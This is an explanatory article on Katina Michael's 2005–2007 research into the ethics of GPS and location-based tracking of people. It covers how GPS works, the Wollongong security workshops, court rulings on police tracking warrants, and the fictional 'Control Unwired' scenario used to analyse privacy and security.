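# Katina Michael on location-based services and the ethics of GPS tracking

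## Katina Michael's research programme and workshops on location tracking

A location-based service (LBS) is an application that uses the position of a person, animal or thing for purposes such as navigation, emergency help or monitoring. By 2005 drivers could buy navigation units, parents could buy a watch that reported a child's location, and several governments were fitting convicted offenders with tracking devices. Between 2005 and 2007 Katina Michael, an information technology lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, published papers with students and colleagues on the social, ethical and legal consequences of such services. She studied what she called "humancentric" uses, those that locate or identify people rather than goods.

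Michael came to the subject from industry. According to her profile page at Arizona State University, her later employer, she worked at Nortel Networks, a Canadian maker of telecommunications equipment, from 1996 to 2001 and joined Wollongong in 2002. At Nortel she planned networks for mobile operators. Her doctorate, finished in 2003, was on the development of automatic identification technologies.

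From 2004 to 2009 she and Martin Dawson directed Wollongong's IP (Internet Protocol) Location-Based Services research group, in collaboration with Andrew Corporation, an American supplier of communications infrastructure. In August 2005 Andrew Corporation (2005) announced that it had bought parts of Nortel's wireless location business and was hiring about 40 of Nortel's staff in Wollongong. In March 2006 it opened an enlarged research centre on the university's campus, and Andrew Corporation's *Andrew Expands New Wollongong, Australia R&D Center* (2006) names Dawson as one of the company's directors for the region. The group therefore started before Andrew arrived. Michael's curriculum vitae, the University of Wollongong's *Katina Michael*, lists an informal link with Nortel's location programme from 2003 to 2005.

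The business that changed hands made "mobile location centres", systems that calculate the position of phones on an operator's network. Andrew advertised them for finding children, stranded motorists, delivery fleets and emergency callers. Michael's students had already built tracking software with Nortel's sponsorship, including a vehicle fleet tracker in 2005. Her group worked alongside the engineers whose products it was assessing, which gave it technical knowledge that most critics of surveillance lacked. This relationship was also a potential conflict of interest, although the papers argue for more caution than a vendor would want.

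Her regular co-authors in these years were M.G. Michael, who also edited the workshop proceedings with her; Holly Tootell, a doctoral student working on location services and "the price of security"; and Amelia Masters, with whom she classified the uses of implanted identification chips as control, convenience or care. Two of the central papers grew out of honours theses, the research projects that end an Australian honours degree. Andrew McNamee wrote on the ethics of tracking people in real time with GPS, and his work contributed to the 2006 review of tracking products. Laura Perusco wrote on humancentric uses of precise location services, and her thesis led to a 2005 conference paper and the fictional scenario of 2007.

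These projects were small and relied mainly on documents, patents and company websites. Michael's *Study Leave Report* (2005) covers six months in which she had nineteen papers published, presented or accepted. In it, she described herself as one of the few authors writing on the social side of location services, and hoped for larger projects with "findings that carry more weight". Her description of herself is fair, though her 2005 paper with Perusco does draw on earlier work about trust in monitored workplaces, children's views of being tracked and the coercive use of location devices.

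### How a system locates a person

The Global Positioning System (GPS) consists of satellites that broadcast radio signals and receivers that use those signals to calculate their own position. Each signal carries the time it left the satellite and data on the satellite's orbit. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to calculate its distance from the satellite. A satellite directly overhead is about 20,000 kilometres away, and its signal arrives in about seven hundredths of a second.

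One distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around that satellite. A second narrows the possibilities to the circle where two spheres meet, and a third to two points, one of which usually lies far from the Earth's surface. Three satellites would therefore be enough if the receiver kept perfect time. It does not: satellites carry atomic clocks, receivers carry cheap ones, and an error of a millionth of a second shifts every measured distance by 300 metres. The receiver deals with this by treating its own clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite *i*, at the known position (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), it has the equation

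c·tᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c·b

where tᵢ is the measured delay, c the speed of light, b the clock error and (x, y, z) the position it wants. Four unknowns require four equations, so a three-dimensional fix needs four satellites.

The receiver does not need to transmit anything in this procedure, and the satellites keep no record of who receives their signals. Tracking begins only when the device stores its positions for somebody to collect later, or sends them over a phone or radio link. Citing the geographers Jerome Dobson and Peter Fisher, *Humancentric Applications of Precise Location Based Services* (Perusco and Michael, 2005) lists the parts that a tracking system needs: a GPS receiver, a radio transmitter, and a geographic information system (software that relates coordinates to streets and buildings). The child's watch worked this way. When a parent asked for a report,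 the watch sent its position to the company's servers, and the parent saw it on a street map or a satellite image.

GPS was one of six techniques that Perusco and Michael compared. Their figures describe equipment of the early 2000s.

| Technique | How it finds a position | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Receiver times satellite signals | 10 m or better |
| Assisted GPS | As GPS, with calculations done outside the mobile device | 1–10 m |
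| Time-based methods | Delay of an electromagnetic signal | 50–150 m |
| Wireless local network | Nearest access point, signal strength or "fingerprint" | 1.5–10 m |
| Bluetooth | Short-range radio contact | 10 cm–10 m |
| RFID | A reader detects a tag without touching it | 1 cm–1 m |

RFID, or radio-frequency identification, uses tags that a reader detects by radio at short range. A tag detected at a doorway is within a metre or so of it, so the location is precise, but the system cannot locate a tag between readers. GPS is less precise but works over most of the Earth's surface, provided that the receiver has a view of the sky.

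Building materials block satellite signals, so GPS fails indoors and does poorly among tall buildings. Perusco and Michael concluded that no single technique would work everywhere and that precise services would have to combine GPS outdoors with wireless networks or RFID indoors. A wireless network can locate a device by fingerprinting. An operator records the signal strengths at many known points in a building, and the system later matches a device's readings against these. For RFID, the building's owner mounts readers on walls and in doorways. WatchIt, a 1995 design, added infrared transmitters, each with its own code, to every room and hallway. The person wore a tag that picked up the nearest transmitter's code and sent it, with the tag's own number, to a central monitor.

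Indoor tracking also changes who holds the location information. A plain GPS receiver calculates its position without sharing it. In a building fitted with RFID or WatchIt, the owner's equipment locates the wearer, who may learn nothing. Assisted GPS is closer to these indoor systems when the network calculates the position. Perusco and Michael sorted existing services into tagging (delivering information when a user nears a chosen spot), tracking (monitoring others) and tracing (finding a route), and argued that all of them involve some tracking because all depend on the user's location. This is true of services that send the position to a provider, but not of a navigation unit that calculates the position and keeps it on the device. The difference matters for any rule about who may collect what information.

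### Counter-terrorism law and the first workshop

Australian law was changing while these papers were being written. After the London bombings of July 2005, the federal and state governments agreed in September on new counter-terrorism powers, and in December Parliament passed the Anti-Terrorism Act (No. 2) 2005. The Act introduced control orders, which let a court restrict a person for up to twelve months at a time without convicting them of an offence. The court had to find, on the balance of probabilities, that the order would substantially help to prevent a terrorist act or that the person had trained with a terrorist organisation. It could then impose a curfew, forbid contact with named people, or require the person to wear a tracking device. The Act also allowed police to detain people preventively for up to 48 hours, and state laws extended the limit to fourteen days.

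Michael submitted her proposal for a workshop that September. One of the papers she wrote for it compared the notion of a tracking device in American and Australian legislation. The Research Network for a Secure Australia, funded by the Australian Research Council, sponsored the workshop, which discussed how security measures affect citizens. *From Dataveillance to Überveillance and the Realpolitik of the Transparent Society* (Michael and Michael, 2007) describes the network's purpose as strengthening research on protecting critical infrastructure from disasters, including terrorist acts.

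The workshop, held at Wollongong on 29 May 2006, covered national security and its social effects in general. Its organisers framed the day as "Security v Civil Liberties". *The Social Implications of Information Security Measures on Citizens and Business* (Michael and Michael, 2006) lists Simon Bronitt, a professor of law, and Marcus Wigan, a professor of transport systems, as invited keynote speakers, and gives an acceptance rate of 38 percent. Identity cards were one topic, and location came up mainly in connection with transport. Wigan and Roger Clarke, a consultant and long-standing writer on privacy, contributed a paper on the social effects of transport surveillance.

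### The second workshop and its vocabulary

The second workshop was on 29 October 2007, again at Wollongong, and this time Michael's location research group organised it with the University of Melbourne. Its title, "From Dataveillance to Überveillance and the Realpolitik of the Transparent Society", contained two terms that recur throughout her work. Michael defined both in *Welcome*, her opening remarks. Dataveillance is Clarke's word, from the 1980s, for the systematic use of personal data systems to investigate or monitor people. Überveillance is M.G. Michael's word for omnipresent electronic surveillance that is "always on" and "always with you", in its final form because the device is inside the body.

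Dataveillance is an observable practice in which an agency matches records and draws conclusions about a person. A stored file of GPS positions fits that definition. Überveillance combines a description with a forecast about implants, and a GPS watch meets only part of it because the wearer can usually take the watch off. Clarke gave the keynote on what überveillance means and what to do about it. In an extract that the University of Wollongong published, he set out an "apocalyptic" reading, in which surveillance covers all space and time and serves an organisation that sees everything and perhaps knows everything. The step from seeing everything to knowing everything is the weakest, because a complete record of where somebody has been can still be inaccurate, and the person who reads it can still misjudge why they were there.

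Only three of the fourteen items on the programme of the Research Network for Secure Australia's *2nd RNSA Workshop on the Social Implications of National Security* had location or tracking as their declared subject. Tootell spoke on automatic identification and location services in national security. Michael and Gregory Rose, an associate professor of law, discussed human tracking technology in police cooperation across borders. Muhammad Usman Iqbal and Samsung Lim, of the University of New South Wales, presented a paper on automated GPS tracking and profiling, or inferring facts about a person from recorded data.

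The other contributions ranged from passport security to the interception of stored messages, and included a panel on detaining terrorism suspects without charge. In the most openly political contribution, *Opposing surveillance*, the sociologist Brian Martin (2007) argued that when people may see surveillance as unfair, its proponents will predictably try to dampen concern, for instance by concealing what they do and devaluing their targets and opponents.

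Michael and Michael report that 73 people registered and that the organisers accepted 63 percent of the papers submitted. At least two experts reviewed each paper. The acceptance rate was far higher than the year before, and Michael was chair, editor and contributor, so publication in these proceedings is weaker evidence of quality than publication in a selective journal. The event was better suited to bringing together people who seldom met, and lawyers, a bank and a defence scientist took part. Entry was free, and the network contributed $7,000. In the survey afterwards, some delegates asked for more on Australian privacy legislation and greater involvement from the intelligence community.

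### Later workshops

The organisers had planned a workshop every two years but at first held one annually. The third, in July 2008, dealt with evidence-based policy. Its programme, *Australia and the New Technologies* (Research Network for Secure Australia, 2008), includes a talk by Clarke and Wigan called "You are where you have been" and one by Anas Aloudat on whether users accept location services. Tracking was more prominent at the fourth workshop, on covert policing, held in Canberra on 7 April 2009. *The Social Implications of Covert Policing* (Bronitt, Harfield and Michael, 2010) collects seventeen papers, including a demonstration of unobtrusive GPS trackers and a study of mass vehicle surveillance in Australia.

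The workshops then turned to newer devices. The sixth, in Sydney in February 2012, covered body-worn and other point-of-view cameras in law enforcement, and the eighth, in Melbourne in 2014, covered remotely piloted aircraft. The series returned to location in November 2018, when Michael opened the eleventh workshop, on data in general, with a talk on location data and the law of search and seizure, according to the event programme, *Data Alive Workshop* (2018), from CSPO, a research consortium at Arizona State University. The twelfth, in May 2019, was about social media and artificial intelligence, and the 2022 meeting was about securitisation, the treatment of matters such as food, health and energy as security issues.

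## The 2006 review of GPS tracking and its ethical framework

Michael, McNamee and Michael wrote *The Emerging Ethics of Humancentric GPS Tracking and Monitoring* for a mobile business conference in Copenhagen in July 2006. The paper reviews GPS products for tracking parolees, truck drivers, teenagers and people with dementia. They wanted to classify the existing uses and draft an ethical framework for judging them. Most of their figures come from the press.

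### Usability context analysis

In a usability context analysis, the researcher studies the applications of a product in much the same way that a case study examines a person, group or organisation. A product here is any interactive device that helps its user with a task. The researcher collects recorded uses of the product and groups them by purpose.

The method comes from Michael and Masters' work on implanted RFID chips, which distinguished control, convenience and care. In *Humancentric applications of RFID implants*, Masters and Michael (2005) set out to describe current applications without the emotion and prediction common in writing about implants. They define the three contexts in *Lend me your arms* (Masters and Michael, 2007). A control application gives the person with the implant power over some part of their life, or gives somebody else power over that person. A convenience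 application makes a task easier, and a care application serves medicine, health or wellbeing.

In the GPS review, Michael and colleagues keep only the second half of the definition of control. They treat control as an intrusive form of supervision, which leaves out people who carry a tracker to manage their own lives.

### Control, convenience and care

The main groups tracked for control are offenders, suspects and employees. Tracked parolees wore a tamper-proof bracelet or anklet that alerted the authorities if they entered a forbidden area, such as a school or park. The review cites an estimate of 120,000 tracked parolees in 28 American states. It also notes Australia's plan to extend the maximum tracking period for terrorism suspects from six months to twelve.

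The cost figures for tracking offenders conflict. Queensland's corrective services minister put GPS monitoring at about A$52,000 per offender a year, only A$1,000 less than prison. In Florida, the estimate for tracking every sex offender was US$8 million a year, against US$56 million for imprisoning them. Another American estimate was US$8 a day to monitor an offender at home and US$100 a day for prison, whereas Queensland's figure for monitoring is about A$142 a day. Scale may explain part of the gap, since the minister concluded that a scheme would need many more offenders to be cost-effective. The American estimates may also omit staff time. A parole officer in Georgia who monitored 17 people said that reading the data could easily take an hour per person every morning, which would be 17 hours a day. Michael and colleagues later write that tracking costs much less than imprisonment, although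 Queensland's figure contradicts this.

Their main example of employee tracking is an American firm, Automated Waste Disposal, which fitted GPS to its trucks to stop speeding and reduce labour costs. Overtime fell from an average of 300 hours a week to 70. This before-and-after comparison from one firm does not show how much of the earlier overtime was unnecessary, or whether drivers now did the same work under more pressure.

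The review's convenience category includes the insurer Norwich Union, which based premiums for drivers aged 18 to 21 on the time of day they drove, and "buddy finder" services that let friends and relatives locate each other. The care category covers children and people with dementia. Teen Arrive Alive, an American service for parents of teenage drivers, cost US$19.99 a month and updated the teenager's location every two minutes.

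The boundaries between these contexts are weak. Japanese schoolchildren with transmitters in their backpacks appear under convenience, as does a company that served suspicious spouses, while other tracked children appear under care. The classification follows the buyer's purpose, but a teenager might well describe a parent's care as control. The categories are reasonable for surveying a market but don't help much in judging whether a use is acceptable.

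### Mason's four headings

Michael and colleagues adapted their ethical framework from one that Richard Mason, a scholar of information systems, published in 1986. Mason divided the ethical issues of the information age into privacy, accuracy, property and accessibility. Michael and colleagues wrote questions about GPS under each of the four headings.

| Heading | Questions |
|---|---|
| Privacy | What location information must a person reveal? What surveillance may parents use on children, and employers on employees? Do police need a warrant to track a suspect? |
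| Accuracy | Who is responsible for correct information? Who answers for errors, and how do injured people get compensation? Does GPS suit dementia wandering? How can errors be kept accidental and not intentional? |
| Property | Who owns the information? What is a fair price for exchanging it? |
| Accessibility | Who may use tracking services? What should access to the information cost? Who receives the equipment? Is it justified to track parolees and sex offenders? |

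Some of these questions had already arisen in practice. In California, several car rental companies wrongly charged customers US$3,000 for supposedly taking a car out of the state. California then became the first American state to ban rental companies from tracking customers by GPS. Providers of tracking services used warranties and disclaimers to avoid liability for errors.

The last question in the table, whether the state may track an offender, fits its heading badly because it concerns punishment and liberty. New Zealand had given its authorities power to monitor people who had already completed their sentences. The country's Law Society objected that this punished people twice for the same crime, and the government replied that the purpose was to prevent offences. The review reports both positions without choosing between them.

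### Dementia under the four headings

According to the 2006 review, dementia affects five percent of people over 65 and twenty percent of those over 80. Someone with dementia who wanders can get lost, injured or killed, and no carer can watch constantly. Supporters of tracking argue that it also gives the person more freedom, because the alternative is often a locked door or a constant companion.

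*Privacy.* The review raises, but does not answer, the questions of what rights a mentally ill person has over their location data and whether a carer may limit where that person goes. Consent is the main difficulty. A person in the early stages of dementia can agree to carry a tracker and say who may see its data, but may later be unable to renew or withdraw that agreement. Recording the person's decision early and reviewing it as the illness progresses would respect their wishes better than leaving the decision to the family alone, though it cannot settle every later case.

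An inaccurate GPS position can send searchers to the wrong place. Project Lifesaver, an organisation that helps to find people with dementia who wander, judged GPS unsuitable because it lacked reliability, responsiveness, practicality and affordability. Project Lifesaver has an interest in the question because it runs its own search service, but its objection is serious, since a carer who trusts an unreliable device may watch less closely. Michael and colleagues give no figures for how often trackers found people or failed to, so their evidence cannot show whether GPS is suitable.

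*Property.* The review discusses dementia only under the first two headings, but the others apply to it as well. The record of a person's walks could belong to that person, to the family that pays for the service or to the company that stores it. If it belongs to the company, the family may be unable to have it deleted, and an insurer or a care home might want to buy it.

Accessibility depends on whether a family can afford the device and the subscription. It also depends on a satellite system that the American government had planned to shut down in places during a national crisis. Access to the information can also be too wide, since every relative, neighbour or care worker who can log in knows when the wearer is alone.

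### Disclosure only when something unexpected happens

The review's most practical proposal is that in many cases nobody needs to know a person's location unless that person does something unexpected. Parents would hear only that a child was absent from school or speeding, carers that a patient was wandering, parole officers that a parolee had left the home zone, and employers that a vehicle had made an unnecessary detour.

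This would be a real improvement over a map that a parent or employer can open at any time, but it would limit only what people see, while the system kept collecting the same data. To detect someone leaving a zone, the system must check their position against its boundary all day, even when nothing happens. Detecting speeding takes at least two positions and the time between them. Detecting an "unnecessary" detour is harder, because the system needs the planned route and somebody must judge the driver's reasons.

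The wearer's privacy therefore depends heavily on where the position is compared with the boundary. If the tracker stores the boundary and checks it internally, it can transmit nothing until the wearer crosses the line, and no outsider acquires a history of the wearer's movements. If the provider's server does the checking, the provider receives every position and could keep them all. The review does not specify which design is meant. The child trackers it describes were closer to the second, since parents looked up positions through the company's website or a telephone line.

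Location errors can also cause false alarms. A tracker that records a position every two minutes records 720 a day. If one in a thousand wrongly places a person outside the zone, a carer will receive about five false alarms a week. Waiting for a second reading before raising the alarm would prevent some of these but delay the warning when the person really had left. Someone must also decide what counts as unexpected, and when the person being tracked is a teenager or an employee, that decision is itself a form of control.

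### Children and employees

Parents who favour tracking argue that it improves the chance of finding a lost or abducted child. Those who had lost children in drink-driving accidents told reporters that the purpose was safety, not spying. On the other side, Michael and colleagues ask whether a child has any say in being tracked, and up to what age a parent may decide. They cite the psychologist Christy Buchanan, who warned parents not to think they could prevent every mistake, since mistakes are part of growing up. Simon Davies of the campaign group Privacy International thought that some parents might become obsessed.

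Later research offers some evidence on this dispute. In *Using a Social-Ethical Framework to Evaluate Location-Based Services*, Abbas, Michael and Michael (2014) describe a 2010 study in which Boesen and colleagues interviewed families. The parents had started tracking because they already lacked trust in their children, and they reported better behaviour afterwards. These are the parents' own accounts, and children who behave better while tracked may not have learned to act responsibly alone. Abbas and colleagues also cite the argument that children who resent a tracker may switch it off, so that it cannot help in an emergency. The case for tracking is therefore strongest for young children and specific dangers, and it weakens as children become able to object to tracking and evade it.

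Employees can object from the start, but they have less power than the employer. A Chicago truck driver quoted in the 2006 review feared that managers would count every minute against drivers. The review adds that tracking might continue outside working hours. Managers replied that they were entitled to know that staff were doing the work they were paid for. According to Abbas and colleagues, the philosopher John Weckert identified a vicious circle in which monitoring reduces trust and low trust creates demand for more monitoring. They also cite researchers who suggest that employers may start monitoring because of earlier misconduct. A firm with a documented problem therefore has a better case for tracking than one that tracks everybody as a precaution.

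### From questions to regulation

Michael and colleagues end their analysis with reasons for and against each application. For children, they list the chance of finding a lost child as a benefit, and the invasion of privacy and the child's lack of choice as objections. They do not rank these reasons or say how to resolve conflicts between the four headings. Such conflicts are common. More frequent readings, for example, improve accuracy but reveal more about the wearer. Two people could use the framework carefully and reach opposite conclusions about the same device. Designers and ethics committees can use it as a checklist, but they have to supply their own priorities.

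Michael's later work with Roba Abbas, a Wollongong researcher, moved towards regulation. In *Sketching and validating the location-based services (LBS) regulatory framework in Australia*, Abbas, Michael and colleagues (2013) mapped the rules that applied to location services. They found laws on privacy, telecommunications, surveillance and national security, as well as industry guidelines, and concluded that together these dealt inadequately with location data. In a later literature review, *The regulatory considerations and ethical dilemmas of location-based services (LBS)*, Abbas, Michael and Michael (2014) recommended that future research address technical, social and environmental factors together, and that the people and companies affected help make the rules.

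The socio-ethical framework of the same year widened the inquiry from the handling of information to effects on society, with control and trust as its main themes. Its four components are human purpose, morality, justice and principles. All four had already appeared, with nearly the same subheadings, in a table near the start of the 2006 paper, which made little use of them. Abbas and colleagues call their account preliminary and leave testing it to further research. The framework still gives no order of priority, so a regulator could use it to decide what to consider but not what to permit.

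### When police need a warrant

Michael and colleagues did take a position on one question in the 2006 framework, whether police should need a warrant for GPS tracking. Several American courts had reasoned that tracking a car by GPS was no different from following it along the street. Michael and colleagues disagreed because people are more likely to notice a person following them than a small device, GPS works where officers cannot follow, and software can analyse the digital record immediately. They concluded that warrants were essential, because without them police could put trackers on anyone.

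Their account of the leading case was out of date. They wrote that the case of William Jackson, a Washington man convicted of murdering his daughter, was the first to establish that police need no warrant for a GPS device. Their source was a May 2003 newspaper article, and according to its headline a court had yet to decide the point. The state's Court of Appeals had ruled against Jackson, but on 11 September 2003 the Washington Supreme Court held that the state constitution required a warrant. According to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Attachmnent of GPS Devices to Private Vehicles Requires a Warrant* (2003), the judges distinguished GPS from binoculars or a flashlight, which only sharpen an officer's senses, because a tracker replaces the officer and can do so around the clock for long periods. Jackson's conviction stood because the police had obtained two valid warrants.

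Because of the mistake, the review lacked a precedent for its own view. Gregson's *Washington court rules police must have warrants for GPS devices on vehicles* (2003) reported that the court also reasoned that without a warrant requirement nothing would limit police use of the devices. Aronson's *Do Police Need A Warrant In Order To Use Global Positioning System* (2003) criticised the ruling, arguing that the judges had let the novelty of the technology distract them from established legal categories. The dispute is over whether cheap, continuous observation differs in kind from an officer's observation of the same public roads. The later federal cases have favoured the view that it does.

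*Jackson* applied only in Washington. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court held that attaching a GPS tracker to a car and using it to monitor the car's movements is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by government. The Court did not decide whether every such search requires a warrant, although the ACLU of Washington, a civil liberties group, welcomed the unanimous decision as a ruling that police need one.

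Police can also obtain locations without attaching a device, by asking a phone company for its records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that obtaining such records is also a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their physical movements. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the case concerned days or months of data about a known suspect. The ruling left doubt about shorter periods.

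U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June, dealt with a few hours of data and with suspects whom the police could not name. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, officers obtained a "geofence" warrant, which starts from a place and time and looks for the phones that were there. The process had three steps:

1. Google supplied anonymised locations for every phone within 150 metres of the building, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it.
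2. The police narrowed the list, and Google supplied two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including movements outside the circle.
3. The police narrowed it again, and Google identified three users, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

The data came from Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly twenty metres. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had voluntarily given the data to Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Court rejected the government's case six to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that people do not give up their privacy by using ordinary phone services. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in this data.

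The majority pointed out that, although the period was short, the police were choosing their two hours from a database that covered everything. Disclosure by exception has the same weakness when a provider keeps the full record. A parent or carer may see only the alarms, but an investigator can ask for the rest.

Geofence warrants remain available. The Court decided that obtaining the data was a search. It sent the case back to the appeals court to determine whether this warrant was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). The trial judge had found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under an exception for police who act in good faith.

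The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so these rulings leave tracking by parents, employers and insurers to ordinary legislation. In *Location and Tracking of Mobile Devices*, Michael and Clarke (2013) found very limited safeguards against location surveillance by companies or police, and called on legislatures to act through domestic law and international agreements.

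## The "Control Unwired" scenario and its account of control, trust, privacy and security

Courts and legislatures usually deal with a technology only after people have started to use it. In *Control, trust, privacy, and security*, Perusco and Michael (2007) tried to work out the consequences of location services earlier, by writing a short story, "Control Unwired", set in a plausible future Australia. They then analysed the ethical problems its events raise.

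### How the authors built the scenario

They define a scenario as an "internally consistent view of what the future might turn out to be". It combines separate forecasts into one picture that a layperson can follow. Their method, TAIDA, comes from a book on scenario planning by Lindgren and Bandhold and has five steps:

1. Track: identify present conditions that may affect the future in question.
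2. Analyse: consider what those conditions could lead to.
3. Image: use intuition to create a plausible future that readers grasp emotionally as well as intellectually.
4. Decide: determine what to do about the issues that the scenario raises.
5. Act: recommend measures that address them.

In their 2005 conference paper, Perusco and Michael used only the first three steps and mainly gathered evidence for a later story. They read patents, company websites and academic forecasts. Lucent Technologies, for example, had patented a system that could open a garage door as its owner approached home, and LocatioNet held a patent for letting one phone user find another on a map. Patents are good evidence that a service is technically possible, but they don't reliably show that anyone will buy it.

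Perusco and Michael also found that earlier scenarios were either too brief or too optimistic. The most comprehensive came from Project Oxygen, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology plan to make computing available everywhere, and it presented only benefits. Dobson and Fisher had gone to the other extreme with "geoslavery", their word for coercive control over where another person goes. Perusco and Michael wanted a realistic story that covered both the benefits and the dangers.

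Thirty-five of the 2007 article's 76 references support details of that story, and they vary in strength. The authors cite a casino that tagged its wardrobe as support for an RFID tag sewn into a shirt. A telephone that rings only in the room where its owner is standing comes from Bill Gates's 1995 book of predictions, *The Road Ahead*. The least plausible device is a parole implant smaller than a grain of rice that produces daily logs of the wearer's movements. A chip of that size could hold an RFID tag, but a GPS tracker also needs a power supply, an antenna and a transmitter. The authors cite a company's announcement of a prototype and do not explain how the smaller chip would work.

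Perusco and Michael analyzed their own story using deconstruction, a kind of literary criticism. Critics normally use it to expose an author's ideological limits by examining what a text includes, what it omits and which opposites it sets up. Perusco and Michael instead used it to identify the issues underlying the story's events. This removed a useful check, because a critic using the ordinary method would have asked why they chose these events and why they set privacy against security.

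### The five episodes

In "Vulnerability", Kate, a young lawyer, leaves her office at eleven at night and tries to order a taxi with her phone. Tall buildings block the GPS signal, and a man in a long coat follows her as she looks for open ground. The signal returns, a taxi arrives within thirty seconds and the man retreats. The episode is about dependence on a service that can fail, and the authors ask why she did not call a taxi before leaving.

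"Liberty" is about Kate's father, Colin, who is over sixty and has angina. Since he collapsed, his wife Helen has made him wear a tracking bracelet and a tagged shirt. While she is away on business, the bracelet's battery runs out, and Colin cuts the tag from his shirt and goes for a walk. The story is meant to show how care can turn into control and weaken trust between two people who love each other.

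In "Association", their son Scott, a parole officer, meets his friend Janet for lunch. He praises the new implants because nobody can see them, they relieve crowded prisons and they let him supervise more than a hundred parolees, up from fifty or sixty. The government may also implant "persons of interest" who have committed no crime. Janet asks what would stop it from tracking everyone. The conversation illustrates how technology spreads through cost and fear as well as technical progress.

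In "Policing", Scott visits Doug, a man convicted of aggravated sexual assault, and passes a scanner over his arm. The chip responds, and Scott leaves satisfied. "Duplicity" reveals that a friend of Doug's had already cut the chip out and that Doug had taped it over the scar. Doug leaves the chip in front of the television and goes out to find a young lawyer in a grey suit. The scan had confirmed that the chip worked, and Scott took that as proof that he knew where Doug was.

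### Colin's autonomy and the tracking of suspects

Perusco and Michael explain Colin's walk with psychoanalytic work on resistance. People resist intrusions to protect their autonomy, and those whose resistance is bypassed may feel helpless and push back. Perusco and Michael therefore recommend that families plan any monitoring in partnership with the older person. This suits Colin well, since his heart condition does not affect his judgement. He might have agreed to an alarm that sent his position only when he pressed it.

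However, the story cannot show that Helen is wrong, because its account of Colin ends as he sets out, enjoying his freedom. If it had continued to a second collapse in an empty park, the bracelet would have looked prudent.

Durocher's three "Laws of LBS", which Perusco and Michael quoted in 2005, would not settle the couple's argument either. They are modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Under the first, location information must not allow a person to come to harm. The second gives people complete control over their own location information unless this conflicts with the first, and the third lets providers make a profit within those limits. Colin could appeal to the second law, but the first would override it whenever Helen could point to a danger. Perusco and Michael thought the laws useful for debate but probably ineffective without enforceable regulation.

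The implants for "persons of interest" extend the tracking that Australia's 2005 counter-terrorism laws already allowed. Perusco and Michael object on the basis of retributivism, the theory that punishment should be proportionate to an offence and to the offender's culpability, so any punishment without an offence is disproportionate. A government could give New Zealand's answer, that such tracking is prevention, not punishment. Proportionate punishment would then be the wrong test, and the government would have to show that tracking prevents attacks.

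The authors have a better argument on that point. The London bombers of July 2005 had escaped police notice, so a scheme for tagging suspects would have missed them. Tagging might still help in other cases, since some attackers may be known beforehand. The authors make both arguments but decline to judge whether such laws are proper. Abbas and colleagues later went further, concluding from the 2006 version of the argument that pre-emptive monitoring could be considered fundamentally flawed.

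### Three kinds of user and two models of risk

Perusco and Michael distinguish people by how much choice they have. Voluntary users, such as drivers with navigation units, gain convenience and perhaps faster help in an emergency. They can switch the device off, but have little control over who gets the data. Mandatory users include tracked parolees and children. Their records could clear them of a crime as well as implicate them, but they lose privacy and independence, and a data leak could be very serious for them. Non-users keep their privacy and independence, but may wait longer for help and may attract suspicion for opting out. The risk of suspicion would grow with the number of users and could make a formally voluntary service hard to refuse.

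The authors consider it obvious from this comparison that individual privacy conflicts with the safety of society. However, most of the benefits and drawbacks they list affect the same person. Kate accepts some loss of privacy for her own safety, and her decision has little effect on society. The conflict they describe arises mainly when a government tracks people without their consent.

They had described the conflict as a dichotomy a year earlier, with M.G. Michael as third author, in *Location-Based Services and the Privacy-Security Dichotomy* (Perusco, Michael and Michael, 2006). In the 2007 article, each side of the conflict has three components, which the table arranges in pairs.

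| | Privacy risk | Security risk |
|---|---|---|
| What the authorities know | Omniscience: tracking is mandatory, so they know almost everything about people's movements | Limitedness: they know little about people's activities |
| Weak protection | Exposure: outsiders can get into the location system | Vulnerability: people and infrastructure are imperfectly protected |
| Motive | Corruption: somebody stands to gain by misusing or altering the data | Fraudulence: somebody has a motive to commit crimes |

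The risk is serious when all three components are present, and removing one lowers it. The models include no scale for measuring any of the components, so a designer can use them to look for weaknesses but not to rank one system against another.

The security model fits Doug's pursuit of Kate closely:

- *Limitedness.* The parole office knows where the chip is but not where Doug is. Scott could have reduced this gap by checking that the chip was still under the skin.
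- *Vulnerability.* Kate is alone in a deserted street with a phone that has no signal. A taxi ordered from her office would have removed most of the danger.
- *Fraudulence.* Doug wants to attack her. Treatment might change that, while prison would take away his opportunity and leave the motive.

Only the first remedy requires the authorities to know more about anybody. Kate's taxi would have made her safer without reducing Doug's or anyone else's privacy. In the top row of the table, therefore, reducing one risk increases the other, because limitedness falls and omniscience rises as the authorities learn more. In the other two rows, a government can reduce either risk without increasing the other.

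Perusco and Michael cite an American study to show that monitoring fails in practice. The authorities caught about 75 percent of electronically monitored "walk-offs" within 24 hours, but the rest stayed free for longer and had time to commit other offences. If the study counted only absences that the authorities had noticed, the true capture rate would be lower, because the study would have missed offenders like Doug, who appear to be at home.

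The privacy model works less well for Colin. Nobody breaks into the system that tracks him, and Helen has no wish to abuse what she learns, so two of the model's three components are missing. He has still lost most of his privacy. The model covers the danger that somebody will misuse location data, but it largely leaves out the burden of being watched by a person who means well.

### Whether people must trade privacy for security

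The authors' "principal question" is how much privacy people are willing to trade for more security. They present applying this question to location services as their original contribution. Rodríguez Casal (2004), in *Impact of location‐aware services on the privacy/security balance*, had already examined how processing location data would affect that balance, drawing on a report to a committee of the European Parliament. The three-part risk models are more likely to have been new.

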